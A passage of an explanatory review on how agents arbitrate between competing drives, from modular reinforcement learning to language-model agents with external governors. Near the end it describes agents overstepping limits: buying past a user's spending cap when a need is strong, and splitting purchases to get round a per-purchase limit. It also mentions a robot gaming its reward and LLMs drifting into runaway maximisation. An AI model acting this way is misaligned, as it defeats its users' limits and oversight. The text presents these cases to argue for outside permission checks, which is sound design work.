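The agent waits, faces the same values on the next step, and so keeps waiting until it dies. Each module's prediction is reasonable on its own, but the agent can't both eat and drink on the next step.

Russell and Zimdars solved this with a learning method called Sarsa, which updates each value using the action the agent actually takes next. While the agent waits, both modules update the value of waiting using the value of waiting again, so it falls by up to 10% per step. If each update fully replaced the old estimate, the total would drop from 17.1 to 11.2 after four steps, and the agent would go midway. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 6, or 5.4, to each module, for a total of 10.8. Going midway totals 12, so the agent would still prefer it.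 Russell and Zimdars report that the agent as a whole learns an optimal policy if every module uses Sarsa, but not if each uses Q-learning.

Humphrys's modules used Q-learning, but W-learning can't select waiting here because it chooses only among the modules' favourite actions. Acting at once is always worth more to a module than waiting, so no module proposes waiting. Restricting the choice to favourites rules out the midway compromise, but also some bad compromises that come from overoptimistic values.

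The modules also need to discount the future at the same rate. Suppose food that the hunger module values at 10 and water that the thirst module values at 8 lie side by side, five steps away. If the hunger module's values halve with each step of delay and the thirst module's fall by 10%, the food is initially worth 0.3 and the water 4.7, so the agent sets off to drink. When it arrives, the food is worth 10 and the water 8, so it eats instead, although neither need has changed.

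Humphrys objected that adding values is probably a bad idea when there are many modules. Suppose a predator is near. Fleeing is worth 10 to the escape module and nothing to five others, while staying is worth 2.5 to each of those five and nothing to the escape module. Staying totals 12.5 and fleeing 10, so an agent that adds values stays. W-learning would make it flee, because the escape module would lose 10 by staying and no other module would lose more than 2.5 by fleeing. But if 10 is the true value of escaping on a common scale, staying is the better choice. The objection matters if the designer has set the value of escape too low, for example by ignoring the meals the agent would miss if it died.

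### Arrow's theorem inside one agent

If no reliable common scale exists, the designer might look for a rule that doesn't need one. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that no fully satisfactory rule is possible. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the argument, which treats the agent as a society whose modules vote on its next action. It rests on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. With three or more actions, no rule can have all of these properties:

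- Universality: the rule works for any set of modules.
- Unanimity: if every module prefers an action, the rule selects it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one module's values by a constant doesn't change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no module always gets its way.

The argument applies to agents whose modules come from different programmers. If one programmer writes a module for finding food and another writes one for avoiding wolves, the modules' reward scales may be unrelated. Scale invariance would let a designer combine the two modules without changing either.

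For an agent whose drives were designed together, scale invariance is the easiest property to give up. Summing keeps the other four properties, since it works for any set of values, follows a unanimous preference, compares any two actions using only their own totals and makes no module a dictator. The theorem therefore allows hunger and thirst to be reconciled if the designer specifies how much one matters relative to the other, or gives up another property.

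Alternatively, the arbitrator can rescale each module's values so that its worst action scores 0 and its best scores 1, and then add them. Eating and drinking each total 1, and midway totals 0.6 + 0.67, about 1.27. Tripling thirst's values no longer affects the result, but noticing a new option can. Suppose the agent notices a poisonous plant, and eating it is worth −40 to hunger and 0 to thirst. Hunger's scale now runs from −40 to 10, which squeezes its other values together.

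| Action | Total without the plant | Total with the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | 1 | 1 |
| Drink | 1 | 1.8 |
| Midway | 1.27 | 1.59 |
| Eat the poisonous plant | – | 0 |

The agent switches from midway to drinking because of a plant that it would never eat. This breaks the independence property.

Multiplying the values instead of adding them comes closer to getting around the theorem. Eating and drinking each have a product of 0, and midway has 36. Tripling thirst's values triples every product, so midway still wins. If all values are positive, multiplication has the other properties too, but universality requires a rule that can also handle negative values, such as a penalty for meeting a predator. The product also depends on where each module sets its zero point. Adding 10 to all of thirst's values doesn't change what the thirst module prefers, but it makes the products 100 for eating,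 0 for drinking and 96 for midway, so the agent eats.

Universality is also more than many agents need. Suppose a third drive, safety, ranks the midway position first. If each module has one vote, midway beats both eating and drinking by two votes to one, whatever units the modules use. Voting can fail when preferences form a circle, but that can't happen with an odd number of drives if all the options lie along one path and each drive likes a position less the further it is from its favourite. A designer who knows the agent's world can check whether these conditions hold. However, voting ignores intensity, so two mild preferences can outvote an urgent one.

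#### A dictator with its own goal

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas proposed giving up the non-dictatorship condition. One module, which they called a "benevolent dictator", would choose which of the others to follow, but they did not specify how. Simpkins and Isbell filled this gap with an algorithm called Arbi-Q. Its arbitrator is a separate learner with its own reward, based on how well the agent does overall. It learns which module to follow in each situation without using the modules' values.

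Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q on a simulated rabbit that had to find food and avoid a wolf. The food module received 1 for each meal and −0.1 for each step without one. The wolf module received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for each step without doing so. With these rewards, Arbi-Q did about as well as an agent that summed the modules' values. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by 10 lowered the score at which the summing agent settled but did not reduce Arbi-Q's performance.

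This confirms that Arbi-Q doesn't depend on the modules' scales, which follows from its design. It is a less convincing test of how well Arbi-Q balances drives, because Simpkins and Isbell compared the methods using the same score that the arbitrator received as its reward: 1 for eating, 0.5 for a safe step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf. The summing agent never received this reward.

The arbitrator's reward also means that the designer again has to set an exchange rate between drives, in this case by making a meal worth twice as much as a safe step. Making this decision once for the whole agent is easier than adjusting every module, but the designer can still get it wrong. Humphrys mentions accidentally designing an overall reward for his house robot under which the best strategy was to jump in and out of its plug forever.

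Like W-learning, Arbi-Q always carries out one module's preferred action, so it could learn when to eat and when to drink but would never choose a compromise, such as a position midway between food and water. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues) addresses how to combine modules with misaligned reward scales in agents that use deep learning.

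### One learner or several?

A single learner could avoid combining modules by learning the value of each action to the agent as a whole. It would need no arbitrator, but it would still need an overall reward. With unlimited experience, it could do at least as well as any set of modules, because it could learn whatever policy they produced. In practice, how well it compares depends on how quickly it learns.

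Dulberg and colleagues (2023), in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, compared a single learner with a set of learners that each served one need. They found that the separate learners explored better and adapted more readily to changing environments, and attributed this partly to the modular architecture itself. They suggested that the same principles might explain why people have long described themselves as made up of "multiple selves".

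The midway position suggests how separate drives could encourage exploration. A single learner that discovers this position early may stay there, because every other action it has tried has a lower total. In an agent with separate modules, growing thirst can raise the values of actions related to water enough that the agent leaves, even if its hunger module assigns a higher value to staying. The agent then sees parts of the world it would otherwise have missed. This would matter most when the world changes, for example if the midway position runs out of food.

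Separate modules also have less to learn. On a grid with 25 squares, the rabbit, the food and the wolf can be arranged in 25³, or 15,625, ways. The food module uses only the positions of the rabbit and the food, and the wolf module uses only those of the rabbit and the wolf, so each has 25², or 625, situations to learn.

For Humphrys's house robot, a single learner scored 6.285, while separate modules with a learned switch scored 13.641. The switch learned from the same overall reward as the single learner, so dividing up the problem more than doubled the score without changing what counted as success. But the single learner used small neural networks from the 1990s, with ten hidden units each, and Humphrys acknowledged that it had no time to experience all of the roughly 1.2 million possible situations. A larger network with more training might close much of the gap.

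Modules also lose information when each bases its bids on only part of the situation. When the robot's fire module detected smoke, it had to bid the same amount whether or not the dirt module favored the same direction. Basing bids on the full situation raised W-learning's score from 13.446 to 14.871. With tables, this would have increased the eight modules' combined memory from 1,600 stored numbers to 9.6 million, so Humphrys used neural networks instead.

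### Habits, plans and reflexes

An agent may also have to choose between different ways of serving the same drive. A habit favours actions that have earned rewards before. A planner predicts what each action will lead to. A reflex-like response, which psychologists call Pavlovian, draws the agent towards cues that have preceded good outcomes and away from those that have preceded bad ones.

Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, combine all three in a design for agents such as drones. An arbitrator mixes the habitual and planned values:

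value = *p* × planned value + (1 − *p*) × habitual value

The weight *p* rises when the planner has been more reliable than the habit. The arbitrator estimates the reliability of each from its recent errors. The habit's errors are differences between the expected and actual reward, and the planner's are differences between the predicted and actual situation.

Suppose the agent has just eaten its fill. Habit still gives eating a value of 8 and drinking 5, while the planner, which takes the full stomach into account, gives eating 1 and drinking 7. The agent drinks if *p*, the weight on the planner's values, is above 1/3. Reliability could set this weight if *p* were the habit's average error divided by the sum of both average errors. If the habit's error is 0.2 and the planner's is 0.3, *p* is 0.4. Eating then has a value of 5.2 and drinking 5.8, so the agent drinks.

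The problem of units arises here too. If the designer halves all the reward numbers, the habit's error falls to 0.1, but the planner's error stays at 0.3 because it measures something else. The weight *p* drops to 0.25, and the agent eats. An arbitrator that compares the two errors therefore has to convert them to a common scale first.

Guidi and colleagues add the Pavlovian response as a bias on particular actions. The agent then chooses at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be chosen. With a temperature of 1 in the equation that ACT-R also uses, the agent in the example would eat 35% of the time. If the sight of food added 2 to the value of eating, it would eat 80% of the time. Adding 2 to every action's value would have no effect, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between values.

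Guidi and colleagues simulated four agents searching a grid of 24 by 36 cells for a radio transmitter. Radio conditions served as cues. Gates with a clear line to the transmitter were good signs, and areas without GPS were bad ones. The researchers compared learning from rewards alone with versions that added Pavlovian cues, planning or both. Over 60 runs, the version with both learned fastest.

These results support using cues and planning, but they don't show that weighting by reliability helped. To test that, Guidi and colleagues would have had to compare their arbitrator with a fixed mixture of habit and planning. The cues also came with their own rewards, such as 5 for entering a gate, which gave those agents extra guidance.

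#### Does the agent need a switch?

Topalidou and colleagues doubted that the brain needs an explicit mechanism for switching from flexible choice to habit. In their model, both systems influence every movement, and the habit gains control by getting stronger, without any mechanism that measures which system is more reliable.

Suppose each meal at a certain spot adds 0.02 to the bid for eating there, and drinking is worth 0.5. After 10 meals, the agent would not drink until the value of eating fell below 0.3, and after 20 meals, until it fell below 0.1.

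This design is simpler and has no arbitrator whose units can be wrong. But the agent can't detect when its habit has stopped working. If the food became worthless, a reliability-based arbitrator would detect the habit's errors and shift control to the planner. Without an arbitrator, the more often the agent had repeated the habit, the slower it would be to change. Researchers could therefore test the two accounts in animals by changing the value of a reward after different amounts of training. Topalidou and colleagues' experiments with monkeys support the idea that both systems learn at the same time, but this would also be possible with an arbitrator.

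Prediction accuracy can help an agent decide which module's prediction to trust, but it is a poor basis for choosing between drives. In *Q-error as a Selection Mechanism in Modular Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Ring and Schaul had each module estimate its own error in the current situation, and used these estimates to select modules. Choosing the module with the smallest error made sense there because the modules were experts on different parts of one task. When modules serve different drives, an escape module trained on few encounters with predators may have large errors, while a feeding module trained on a thousand meals has small ones. An agent that always followed the more accurate module would keep eating when a predator appeared.

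### Commitment and missed emergencies

A rule that makes a good choice at each step can still make the agent dither. Humphrys ranked his rules by how single-minded he expected them to make the agent, but he did not test the ranking. He expected winner-take-all to produce the most single-minded behavior and summing to produce the most dithering, since an agent that tries to satisfy most of its modules may never finish anything. He placed W-learning in between because one module is usually in control, but the others can correct it when their losses get too large.

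Values that take distance into account already make an agent somewhat persistent. Suppose a drink is worth 9, the water is 20 steps away and the agent discounts the future by 5% per step. From beside the food, the drink is worth about 3.2, so the agent keeps eating until another bite is worth less than that. Once it has walked halfway to the water, the drink is worth 5.4 and the bite it left behind, now 10 steps away, is worth only 1.9, so the agent has less and less reason to turn back as it walks. Modules trained with ordinary Q-learning can miss part of this benefit, because each learns its values as if no other module will take control and send the agent back.

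If the learned values don't provide enough persistence, the designer can force the agent to finish what it starts. Suppose the agent must stay at the food or water for a fixed number of steps each visit. If a predator is equally likely to appear at any moment of the visit, the agent will be stuck for half the visit, on average, before it can respond.

| Length of each visit | Share of time spent walking | Average delay before fleeing |
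|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 80% | 2.5 steps |
| 20 steps | 50% | 10 steps |
| 60 steps | 25% | 30 steps |
| 180 steps | 10% | 90 steps |

Longer visits save walking time, but make the agent slower to respond to an emergency. No single length is good for both.

A switching cost is more flexible because a strong enough bid can overcome it, as with the margin in the first food-and-water example. But if the designer subtracts 4 from the value of every alternative, an agent whose meal is worth 10 will ignore an escape worth 13 as well as a drink worth 11. The designer can avoid this by basing each penalty on what the agent actually loses by switching. Going to the water takes 20 steps of walking, whereas stopping a meal to flee saves the agent's life if the predator is real.

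The time lost to fleeing then depends on how often the agent has false alarms. Suppose running for cover and coming back takes 40 steps, and being caught would lose the agent the 4,000 steps it has left to live. If fleeing always works, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the predator is real exceeds 1%. An agent that follows this rule will run from a lot of harmless noises. With three false alarms in every 200 steps, it would spend 120 of those steps fleeing, which leaves little time to eat or drink. Better perception would help more than a different switching cost. If the agent could rule out most false alarms by looking around for two steps, it could keep its low threshold for danger and still finish its meals.

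## How do agents built on language models divide these roles?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can propose an action and give reasons for it, but it only produces text. A surrounding program, called a runtime or harness, turns the model into an agent by describing the situation to it, reading its reply and carrying out any command in the reply.

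Suppose such an agent controls the body on the path between food and water. The program reads the two deficits and sends them to the model as text, along with the current goal, a summary of recent events and a list of available commands. The model returns a command, which engineers call a tool call, to walk to the water. The program checks that walking is on the list, sends the command to the legs, records the result and starts the next step. In other agents, a tool call might search the web, run code or send a message.

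The model stores nothing new between calls, so the program has to keep the deficits, the goal and the history. The program also determines when to call the model, how often to retry a failed action and when to stop. According to *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), people still write most of this control logic by hand, usually for one kind of work.

Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, describe the split with two functions:

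proposal = LLM(workspace, intention, failure state)

action = G(stored state, proposal)

The language model (LLM) receives the contents of a limited workspace, the goal the agent has committed to and a record of any failure the agent is recovering from. A governor (G) outside the model selects an action that the agent has permission to take. The stored state also includes memories, skills, uncertainty and the remaining budget, but it has no entry for needs, so a designer who wants drives has to add them. Fan and Lan found that current programs often leave the governor implicit in their code or use another model call to select the action.

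### Who compares the needs?

The program can compare the deficits and instruct the model only to find water. A switching margin is then one line of code, and the model just plans the trip. Alternatively, the program can give the model both deficits and let it choose. The model's output might then reflect something nobody wrote a rule for, such as ice on the water hole. But the choice depends on how the model interprets the text on each call, and the designer can't set its switching margin directly.

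Leaving the balance to the model can fail over long runs. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) report systematic failures in language models on simplified tasks with biological and economic themes. In a post on the same research with Datta Gupta, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, they write that many AI safety discussions had focused on reinforcement-learning agents that maximise something without limit, and that they wanted to find out whether language models have the same problem.

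The tasks included using a resource sustainably, keeping one or several quantities near a target, and balancing objectives that had no upper limit but brought diminishing returns. The failures began after the models had succeeded for a while, and long before the history became too long for them to process. They also followed patterns. For example, a model meant to balance several objectives sometimes started maximising one of them without limit.

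A program could miss this failure. Suppose an agent has a food store and a water store, each with a target of 50. Each turn, both stores lose 5 units and the agent adds 10 to one of them.

| Turns | Alternates: food/water | Always eats: food/water | Total in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 100 |
| 1 | 55/45 | 55/45 | 100 |
| 2 | 50/50 | 60/40 | 100 |
| 10 | 50/50 | 100/0 | 100 |

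A program that compared each store with its target could detect the drift on the second turn and instruct the model to drink, while one that monitored only the total would detect nothing, even as the agent ran out of water.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose first posted their tests in September 2025 and revised them in February 2026, so later models may do better. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simpler test, in which eight models controlled agents on a 30-by-30 grid without any instruction to survive. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1, so an agent with 40 units could search for 20 steps or wait for 40. Reproducing required 150 units. The agents faced a conflict over how to use their energy, but they had only one store to refill, so the test can't show whether a model would neglect thirst while satisfying hunger.

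### Which ACT-R and Soar mechanisms have counterparts?

Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures with eight general-purpose runtimes and 42 more specialised systems, using work available by 26 July 2026. They compared mechanisms by what information each one uses, what triggers it and what it changes, rather than by name alone. For example, many runtimes can save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state that it can return to later. Soar's substates also preserve the original problem, but Soar opens a substate in response to a specific kind of failure, and the substate has to return a result.

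| Older mechanism | Counterpart in language-model agents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R's activation, which affects how easily and quickly it retrieves a fact, and its utilities | Memory-R1 and similar systems learn from results how to manage their memories | One rule linking a memory's availability, its retrieval time and the value of the action it supports |
| Soar's typed impasses | PALADIN classifies tool errors and retrieves a way to recover | An isolated substate with its own decisions and a defined way to return the result |
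| Soar's substates | Shepherd can return to an earlier point in a run, copy it and try something else | A typed impasse that opens the copy |
| Soar's chunking | Reflexion and AgentHER use failed attempts to change later behaviour | A learned rule that applies only under the conditions that made the solution work |

The missing connection between Soar's mechanisms could matter when a thirsty agent's command to open a tap fails. Suppose the program queries the model for a way to recover, the model outputs a suggestion to eat instead, and the program replaces the goal of drinking with the goal of eating. If the tap only needed a second push, the agent has given up its goal because of a wrong diagnosis. A substate would have preserved that goal while the agent investigated. The agent might also save the lesson "eat when thirsty near this tap" without the condition that the tap is broken, and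 follow it after somebody repairs the tap.

Fan and Lan identified four other gaps. One is ACT-R's link between memory and action. Another is that none of the systems reviewed had general rules for when to continue, reconsider, suspend or abandon an intention, though some agents store their intentions explicitly or check whether their actions still match them. Without such rules, an agent can drift from its goal or commit too early to the wrong course of action.

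The third gap concerns uncertainty. Several agents use it to decide when to ask for help or stop, but none uses the same estimate for memory, planning, action and stopping. An agent that hears a noise could therefore search its memory as if a predator were unlikely and then plan as if one were certain. The last gap is the lack of a limited workspace in which pieces of information compete for entry and the agent learns from the results which ones to admit.

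Fan and Lan initially listed a sixth gap, in how agents select, check and repair learned skills. They removed it after finding that a system called GraSP already combined all the parts.

Fan and Lan describe their coding of the systems as provisional, and no independent second rater checked it. The codes reflect the most advanced system they found for each mechanism, which may be far ahead of a typical agent. They also did not test whether closing the gaps would improve performance. An isolated substate could protect the thirsty agent's goal, but it would add work to the handling of every failure, including those a simple retry would fix.

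Another way to get Soar's impasses is to use Soar itself, with rules written by a language model. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a model turn ordinary-language descriptions of puzzles about measuring water with jugs of fixed sizes into Soar rules. Soar ran the rules, and a language model acting as a critic suggested corrections based on the results. The system succeeded more than 86% of the time, and its solutions took an average of 1.98 times the optimal number of decision cycles. Soar still selects each action. But each puzzle had a single goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can write good rules for settling conflicts between drives.

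### A proposal for agents with conversational needs

Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, propose storing a conversational agent's needs outside the language model. Their design derives from Psi theory but replaces food and water with needs such as competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, care for the user and legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits). Each need has a target range, so the agent isn't meant to maximise any of them.

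The agent goes through ten stages on each cycle:

1. Perceive the user's message and its context.
2. Estimate how far each need is from its target.
3. Set general controls, such as arousal and attention to detail.
4. Summarise this state as a feeling, such as concern.
5. Appraise the situation.
6. Generate candidate actions.
7. Score them and select one.
8. Carry it out.
9. Compare the outcome with what the agent expected, and learn from the difference.
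10. Limit how much the motivational state can change at once.

Because the third stage comes before the fifth, the same message can lead to different appraisals depending on the agent's needs. The language model helps suggest candidate acts, which are abstract, such as "empathise" or "stay silent". The agent produces the wording only after selecting one, so a programmer could trace a reply back to the needs and scores behind it.

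An action's score is

Σ (weight × support × (1 − *o*₁) × (1 − *o*₂) × …)

where the sum runs over the agent's goals and each *o* is the strength of an objection, from 0 to 1. Support is the geometric mean of the considerations in favour of the action. Considerations of 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.3, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5, so one strong point can't easily hide a weak one.

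Mikeda and Goertzel intend strong objections to have "veto-like force", but in this formula an objection affects only its own goal. For example, if all weights are 1, a worried user asks for a medical diagnosis, and giving a diagnosis raises the strongest possible objection under legitimacy, that objection doesn't affect the other goals.

| Action | Care | Competence | Legitimacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
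| Give a diagnosis | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 1.7 |
| Suggest seeing a doctor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The agent gives the diagnosis. For a real veto, the designer could multiply the whole total by 1 minus the objection, so that an objection of 1 reduces the total to 0, or remove the action before scoring, as a prohibit preference does in Soar.

The agent also scores actions in two ways, quickly by the most pressing need and slowly by all its goals. It combines the two:

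preference = λ × fast preference + (1 − λ) × slow preference

The weight λ rises with urgency and arousal and falls when the situation calls for careful thought. Suppose the fast method gives empathising 0.8 and asking a question 0.2, while the slow method gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The agent empathises if λ is above 0.4 and asks the question if it is below.

Mikeda and Goertzel worked through two examples on paper, a meditation companion and a research assistant, but did not present a complete implemented system or experimental results. Target ranges are a plausible remedy for the runaway maximising that Pihlakas and Kuriakose studied, but they need testing in a system where a language model also interprets the conversation and suggests the actions.

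### An agent that relies on habits under stress

*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests GEMS, a system that controls human characters in simulated 3D homes. A language model proposes actions towards a goal, such as preparing dinner, predicts their results and scores each from 0 to 10. Meanwhile, a habit controller compares the situation with cues in the character's memory. For example, seeing a glass of water might trigger drinking.

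The researchers collected 571 everyday habits from earlier studies and datasets. A language model picked 30 to suit each character's personality and gave each habit a strength from 0 to 1. A habit becomes available only if its cue is similar enough to the current situation. Its strength then affects its chance of becoming a candidate, so a strong habit with the wrong cue can't become one. In a test, the controller retrieved the right habit 84.7% of the time with this method, compared with 71.4% when the researchers multiplied similarity by strength from the start.

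The arbiter is ordinary arithmetic outside the language model. It gives each action a score

*U* = *w*G × *Q* + *w*H × *H*

with *w*G = ρ(1 − *F*) and *w*H = 1 − *w*G. *Q* is the planned value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *H* is the habit strength, which is 0 for an action that only the planner proposed. The constant ρ is the character's general preference for planning. *F* runs from 0 to 1 and tends to rise with stress, cognitive load and depletion, meaning reduced self-control. The action with the highest *U* wins. Bao and colleagues call *U* the action's "overall drive", but it plays the part of a salience.

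Suppose ρ is 0.7 and a character can either clean the stove or follow a habit of sitting on the sofa.

| Action | *Q* | *H* | *U* when calm (*F* = 0) | *U* under strain (*F* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the stove | 0.8 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Sit on the sofa | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

The character cleans when calm and sits down under strain. In one of the researchers' runs, a depleted character named Michael rested on the sofa before starting the housework. But strain favours any habit the situation triggers, whether or not it helps. If the cue had triggered a habit of tidying magazines, strain would have favoured that just as much. If the situation triggers no habit, moderate strain doesn't affect the choice, because it lowers every action's score by the same proportion.

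Bao and colleagues gave GEMS and several earlier agents 30 household goals and ran each goal five times. They used ChatGPT to score the behaviour from 0 to 100. GEMS averaged 88.21 across naturalness, coherence and fit with the character's personality. An earlier agent, ACTOR, averaged 70.52. Giving it the same habit memory raised its average only to 72.30, so access to habits accounted for little of the gap.

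They also tested the effect of strain by raising one of the three factors from 3 to 7 on a scale of 0 to 10. The share of habitual actions rose from 40.92% to 53.06% with *F* in the formula, but only from 35.81% to 36.57% without it.

In a study with 94 people, 35 of 53 found GEMS's written behaviour more human-like than that of a version without habits, and 28 of 41 preferred its videos. When GEMS was compared with real human behaviour, participants chose GEMS in 43.4% of the written comparisons and 46.3% of the video ones. The study used only ten samples from each source, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have affected the results.

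This is good evidence that GEMS seems human-like, but the researchers did not test how well it balances needs. In the experiments, an instruction set its goal, and strain affected how it chose rather than the goal itself. People fall back on habits under stress, so copying this makes a game character more believable. In a household robot, it could cause more mistakes when the work gets difficult.

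### An "artificial id"

Shkolnikov proposes putting the drive in a separate component that can keep adapting after a task ends. This component, the "artificial id", would assign priorities to the agent's pursuits and influence whether each one continues, stops or changes. A language model, the "ego", would determine how to carry them out. The terms come from psychoanalysis, but Shkolnikov uses them only as names for the two functions.

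The experiment tested whether useful control could arise in a component too small for general reasoning. A simulated body moved around a virtual dish containing food. Its controller had just 20 parameters, which converted sensor readings into movement. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When a controller expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over the same body. Controllers that kept the body near food therefore had more time to leave copies, even though nothing rewarded them for approaching food.

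Each condition had 2,048 parallel lineages, lasted 100 controller lifetimes and ran with three random seeds. In the first world, a separate guidance signal already pushed the body towards the moving food. The population settled on an unintended shortcut, a nearly constant backward push that kept the body too slow to change its heading. Together with the guidance, this push held the body just inside the food region without using the sensors. A hand-built controller that used the sensors performed better.

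Shkolnikov then changed the world so that the guidance signal became outdated and a constant push no longer worked well. Occupancy, the share of time spent near the food, rose from 0.034 in the starting population to between 0.684 and 0.856. The best constant push reached 0.405, and a hand-built controller with sensors reached 0.674.

In a third world, Shkolnikov reversed the left and right food signals halfway through. Populations that could no longer mutate kept steering the wrong way, and their occupancy fell below 1%. Populations that kept mutating recovered to above 40.5% with all three seeds.

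The controllers had no explicit objective, but Shkolnikov chose which conditions would prolong their lives, and selection favoured behaviour that exploited those conditions. Adaptation happened across the population, so the result doesn't show that a single controller can develop a new drive. The exact occupancies are also uncertain because there were only three seeds.

The dish had only one need, so the experiment doesn't show how an artificial id would settle a conflict between hunger and thirst. Shkolnikov suggests that several drives could compete or combine inside the id. The experiment did not include a language model, and the coupled system of id and ego remains untested.

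### Keeping permission outside the drive

The backward push was harmless in a virtual dish, but an agent with access to money or files could find shortcuts that cause damage. Shkolnikov would therefore let the adaptive drive change what the agent attempts, but have a separate program control which attempts go ahead.

A penalty inside the agent's own scoring is weaker than an outside check. Suppose, for example, that a research assistant has a need to reduce uncertainty, and a dataset would help. The dataset costs $40, but the user has set a limit of $25 per purchase. The designer scores the purchase at 10 times the strength of the need, minus a penalty of 6 for exceeding the limit.

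| Strength of the need | Score with the penalty | Result with the penalty | Result with an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 − 6 = −1 | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |
| 0.9 | 9 − 6 = 3 | Buys | The program blocks the purchase |

With the penalty, the agent respects the limit only when its need is weak. A penalty of 11 would be enough here, but it could fail if learning later increased the value of information. The outside check compares the price with the limit and ignores the strength of the need, which does not indicate whether the user would approve.

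Learning makes this separation more important. An agent that learns from results may gradually weaken a limit stored among its preferences if exceeding that limit satisfies a need. A limit stored outside those preferences changes only when someone with the authority to change it does so, and the user can withdraw permission without retraining the agent.

The check should also be independent of the language model's reasons. A model can produce a convincing argument for a bad purchase, and a second model that reads the argument may accept it. A program that checks the price against a fixed limit isn't affected by the argument, but it can't judge whether the dataset is worth buying, so a person may still need to approve expensive or irreversible actions.

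Shkolnikov recommends limiting an agent's permissions by resource, type of action, time, budget and risk. The agent should also have its own credentials instead of inheriting all of the user's access. Because circumstances can change after the user grants permission, the program should check each action just before carrying it out, as a safe release step does.

An outside check covers only what its rules describe. If the seller split the dataset into two parts at $20 each, both purchases would pass a limit of $25 per purchase. An adaptive agent that found this way around the limit might keep using it, so the user would also need to set a total budget.

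The agent also has to take each refusal into account. Suppose buying the dataset scores 3 and searching for free papers scores 2. If the program blocks the purchase but leaves it on the list of candidates, the agent will propose it again on the next step, and its need for information will stay unmet. Removing the purchase from the list until the permission changes lets the agent search for free papers instead.
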